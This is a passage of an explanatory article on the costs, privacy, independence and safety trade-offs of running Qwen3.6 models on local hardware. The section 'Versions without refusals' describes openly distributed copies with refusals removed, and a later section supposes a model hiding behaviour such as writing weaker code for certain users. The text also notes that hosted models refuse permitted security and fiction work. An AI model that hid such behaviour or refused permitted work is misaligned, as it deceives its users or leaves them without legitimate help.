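At 50 tokens per second, the card generates 180,000 tokens an hour with the 27B. At the fast host, that output and its accompanying input would cost 0.18 × $6.03 = $1.09. If the computer draws 450W, an hour of electricity costs $0.09, so the owner saves about $1 an hour. The table gives the results for the card and for a laptop, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. The laptop row uses the speed Willison reported and assumes that the owner needs a laptop anyway and spends an extra $2,000 on memory and a faster chip.

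| Purchase | Model | Hosted alternative | Hours of writing | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, $6,000 | 27B | Slow host | 14,800 | 7.4 |
| RTX 5090, $6,000 | 27B | Fast host | 6,000 | 3.0 |
| RTX 5090, $6,000 | 35B-A3B | Most used host | 8,400 | 4.2 |
| Laptop, $2,000 extra | 27B | Slow host | 8,600 | 4.3 |
| Laptop, $2,000 extra | 27B | Fast host | 3,700 | 1.9 |

These estimates favour the hardware because they assume that the model generates text continuously. In practice it also pauses while prompts load, tests run and the developer reads the result. If it generates text for a quarter of the working day, breaking even takes twelve years instead of three. But someone who paid the launch price of $1,999 would break even against the fast host after only about 2,000 hours, so the price of the card matters more than anything else in the calculation.

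Reselling the hardware can lower its net cost. A Hacker News user who spent about $25,000 on a Mac Studio, a MacBook Pro and an RTX 6000 Pro reasoned that selling them after a year would recover most of the money. Prices have been rising, so an early buyer might even make a profit, but the rise may not continue. The user still concluded that buying tokens would have been much cheaper and faster. ChatGPT had answered about 1,000 school maths questions in one night for $25, while two of the local machines, running Gemma 4 31B, answered about 40 in seven hours.

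A card saves more money when it serves many requests at once. Suppose the RTX 5090 ran 32 simultaneous requests on the 35B-A3B and generated 1,000 tokens per second in total. It would replace about $5.50 of hosted tokens an hour and pay for itself in about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a working year. But with the common 4-bit file and a 16-bit cache, each request would have room for only about 13,000 tokens of context. That is enough to sort records or summarize short documents, but too little for most coding agents.

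### Against a frontier subscription

Many developers would compare the card with a subscription to a much stronger model. Ellis puts the best individual coding plans at about $200 a month, so a $6,000 card costs as much as 30 months of one. The card's owner would save that much only by giving up the subscription entirely.

Few of the developers who like Qwen3.6 have gone that far. One of the RTX 4090 owners still uses Claude or GLM-5.2 for complex work but has stopped paying for mid-range models, having found that using them was little better than trying again with Qwen. If that saved $50 a month, a new card would take ten years to pay for itself. Running Qwen to save money makes more sense for someone who already owns the card, as this user did.

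Subscriptions may not stay this cheap. Migdał estimates that a $100 plan buys thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, and advises readers to use the discount while it lasts. Ellis says GitHub Copilot once included 1,500 requests in a $39 plan, then caused a huge backlash by moving its customers to per-token pricing.

Companies that already pay by the token have more to save. Uber limits its developers to $1,500 a month for each AI tool, according to Ellis. If a local model did a fifth of the work of a developer who reached that limit, it would save $300 a month, and the card would pay for itself in under two years. The developer could save almost as much by sending that work to a hosted copy of Qwen3.6, without buying a card.

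### Whether Ellis's card could pay for itself in three months

Ellis writes that his 96GB RTX 6000 Pro paid for itself within two or three months. Thunder Compute's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) gives a launch price of $8,565 and a November price of $16,000. To do that even at the launch price, the card would have to bring in $2,900 to $4,300 a month, the price of 14 to 21 top subscriptions.

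The money saved by not paying for hosted Qwen can't explain this. A card writing 100 tokens per second nonstop for three months, a generous estimate for one agent, would produce about 790 million tokens. At the fast host's prices, these and the matching input would cost about $4,700.

Renting the same kind of card is a closer comparison for a company that wants to control the software. Thunder Compute, which rents out such cards, lists prices from $1.72 to $5.50 an hour, with a median of $3.03. At the top price, a card bought for $8,565 would pay for itself in 65 days of constant use, and at the median price in 118 days. So Ellis's timing is possible, but only if he would otherwise have rented a card around the clock at a high price.

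His claim is more believable if the return comes from supporting customers whose data he won't send to a hosted model. If an hour of an engineer's time is worth $100, the card has to save 86 hours in three months to pay for itself, or fewer than seven a week. A single contract renewed because of a faster answer could be worth more than that. Other developers have little reason to expect the same return unless they too have valuable data that they can't send elsewhere.

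### Privacy

The provider of a hosted model receives every file the agent opens. Running the model locally keeps that text on the owner's machine unless another program sends it out. OpenFaaS, Ellis's company, argues that self-hosted models are in practice the only option for information covered by a non-disclosure agreement, which often includes source code and customer data. That claim is too broad, because some agreements allow approved suppliers. But getting approval takes time, and a small company may find it easier to buy a GPU than to ask every customer for permission.

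Larger companies have similar reasons. JarvisLabs, which sells computing for AI, describes an Indian financial technology company that wanted a coding agent on infrastructure it controlled, because getting internal approval to send all its code to an outside service would have been hard. Migdał adds personal uses, such as questions about medical data that people may not want to share with a US or Chinese company.

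A hosted copy of an open model can still raise privacy concerns. Alibaba itself is one of the hosts for the 27B on OpenRouter, although customers can exclude it. OpenRouter hasn't finished reviewing another host's security practices and labels that host provisional. OpenRouter offers neither Qwen3.6 model through its European routing, which would be a problem for a company that must keep its data in the EU.

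Data can still leave the machine when the model runs locally. The weights are only numbers and can't contact Alibaba, but an agent can run commands that upload files, and a web search tool sends its queries to a search company. Someone with strict privacy requirements therefore has to restrict the agent's network access as well. The owner also becomes responsible for securing the machine, which a hosting company may well do better.

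### Working offline and independence from a supplier

Once downloaded, the model runs offline, so it works on a train or in a laboratory without internet access. No provider can raise its price, limit its use or replace it with another version.

Users can suddenly lose access to hosted models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Migdał mentions the loss of Claude Fable 5 as one reason to value a local model, which "cannot be taken away".

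Qwen3.6 would have been a poor replacement for Anthropic's best models during those 19 days, but it could have kept routine work going, as could other companies' hosted models. Local hardware is most useful as a backup for someone who can't switch to another provider, for example because their contracts have privacy rules that prevent it.

Much of this independence comes from the open weights and doesn't require a GPU at home. OpenRouter lists six companies that host Qwen3.6-27B. If one raises its price or closes, a customer can move to another and keep the same model. Switching wouldn't help if a government barred its companies from offering Chinese models, but a downloaded copy would still run.

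A fixed copy is also useful because it stays the same. In the discussion of Ellis's post, one commenter complains that providers silently send requests to weaker models when their servers are busy, and wants to run a frontier model at home to know exactly what they are getting. Another points out that the instructions built into hosted coding tools change all the time. The owner of a local model can keep the same weights, template and settings for years, which makes it easier to find out why an agent starts failing.

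### The safeguards a hosting company provides

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and that safeguard comes with the download. Other safeguards belong to the service around the model and don't exist on a private machine unless the owner adds them.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Private machine |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can scan requests for signs of abuse | Only the owner sees the requests |
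| Account bans | The provider can cut off a customer | There is no account to close |
| Updates | The provider can correct a fault for every customer | The old file works until the owner replaces it |
| Withdrawal | The provider can stop offering the model | Existing copies keep running |

A provider can also notice patterns that no single conversation shows, such as one customer probing hundreds of companies' systems. When the model runs on private hardware, nobody can connect those requests.

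The lack of automatic updates also affects careful owners. If researchers find that a model often writes code with a particular security flaw, a company that hosts the model can change it or its instructions that day. For copies on private hardware, Alibaba can only publish a new file for people to download, and those who keep an old version for consistency will still have its faults.

Companies that host open models can monitor requests and close accounts, but a banned customer can go to another host or download the weights.

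Owners can set up their own replacements for the safeguards that protect them. A harness can require approval before it runs a command, and a virtual machine can keep the agent away from personal files. These measures don't protect other people from an owner who intends harm.

### Versions without refusals

The model's built-in refusals are also easy to get around. People openly distribute altered versions of open-weight models, including Qwen's, with the refusals largely removed. Getting and running one takes no more technical knowledge than running the original. The refusals therefore protect against accidents and casual misuse much better than against a determined person.

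Many people use these versions for ordinary reasons. Hosted models sometimes refuse to analyse malware or reverse-engineer a program, which is normal work for security researchers, and novelists run into refusals over violent scenes. Download counts don't distinguish these users from criminals. Removing the refusals also doesn't make the model more capable. It still fails at long, unsupervised tasks, which probably limits attackers as much as it does programmers.

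### What officials have said

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

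Four days earlier, the Republican chairs of two US House committees had published a report on a different risk, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among its examples. The chairs accept that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, but they call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

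The chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models, so they evidently don't object to open weights themselves. If the government adopted the ban, hobbyists would not be affected, but a contractor might have to stop using Qwen3.6 even on a laptop with no internet connection.

Neither document appears to name Qwen3.6 or treat models of its size separately. The phrase "cheap open models" could include both Qwen3.6 models, but also far larger ones that attackers rent by the hour. The companies in the House report run large services, so their needs are weak evidence of what a person can do with one GPU.

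### How much harm open models add

The harm that matters for a decision about releasing a model is the difference the release makes:

added harm = harm with the release − harm without it

The British statement is evidence for the first part, since a government agency has seen the results of attackers using open models. It is much weaker evidence about the difference, because some of the same attackers might otherwise have used hosted models, other open models or conventional tools. The trade in resold access shows that criminals also get past hosted services' safeguards, and the models they reach that way can be much stronger than Qwen3.6.

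Evidence on whether Qwen3.6 in particular has increased cybercrime would have to come from investigations that recovered the model an attacker used, or from controlled tests comparing people who had it with people who had only the alternatives. Without either, the claim that these two models have increased cybercrime is a reasonable inference from what they can do, but it is unproven. A model that saves a maintainer an hour on small repairs can presumably save a criminal an hour on a phishing page, and on a private machine nobody has a chance to notice. The claim that the models have added no harm is just as unproven, since private use leaves few traces.

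The benefits of openness are easier to document. Outside researchers have measured how compression affects Qwen3.6's tool calls and where its long answers go wrong, which would be difficult without the weights. Willison, for example, used the successor, Qwen3.8-27B, to repeat an old experiment in which a model adds large numbers and writes the answer in words. He ran it on his own hardware to control the whole setup, whereas an experimenter using a hosted model has to trust that the service doesn't pass the sums to a calculator. The model got 24% of 5,070 sums right without reasoning and 167 of 169 with it.

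Anyone can test the model because its weights are public, but nobody can yet rule out a hidden behaviour, such as writing weaker code for certain users, by examining its 27 billion parameters. The House chairs' security concern therefore can't be dismissed just because the weights are public, though it would be more convincing with an example of such behaviour in a Qwen model.

Wrongly releasing a model is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding one. Alibaba could publish a withheld model's weights later, but it can't recall Qwen3.6 from the people who have it. This is a good reason to test models thoroughly before release, and a stronger one as small models improve. Recalling Qwen3.6 would achieve little now, because anyone can download the more capable Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B.

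### What regulation can reach

Several laws single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is:

training calculations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

By this formula, Qwen3.6-27B would cross the threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, and the 35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, would need more than 500 trillion. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, its 2025 generation, and hasn't given a figure for Qwen3.6. Both models are therefore probably below the threshold.

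A lower threshold would cover them, along with many harmless models. Size is also a poor guide to ability at this scale, since Qwen3.8-27B is far better at long coding tasks than Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size.

Rules of this kind apply to the developer, not to someone who already has the file. US chip controls restrict who can buy advanced processors, especially those for data centres. They may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't affect a 17GB model file downloaded to a MacBook.

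Governments still have some influence. They can require tests before a release, although the United States and Britain have little power over a developer in China. They can ask Hugging Face to remove a file, which would make it harder to find but would not affect existing copies or other download sites. They can control what contractors use through procurement rules like those the House chairs propose, and they can prosecute people for what they do with a model. The most dependable protection against an attack run from a private machine is ordinary security on the target's own systems, which the British agency says would have stopped nearly everything it saw.
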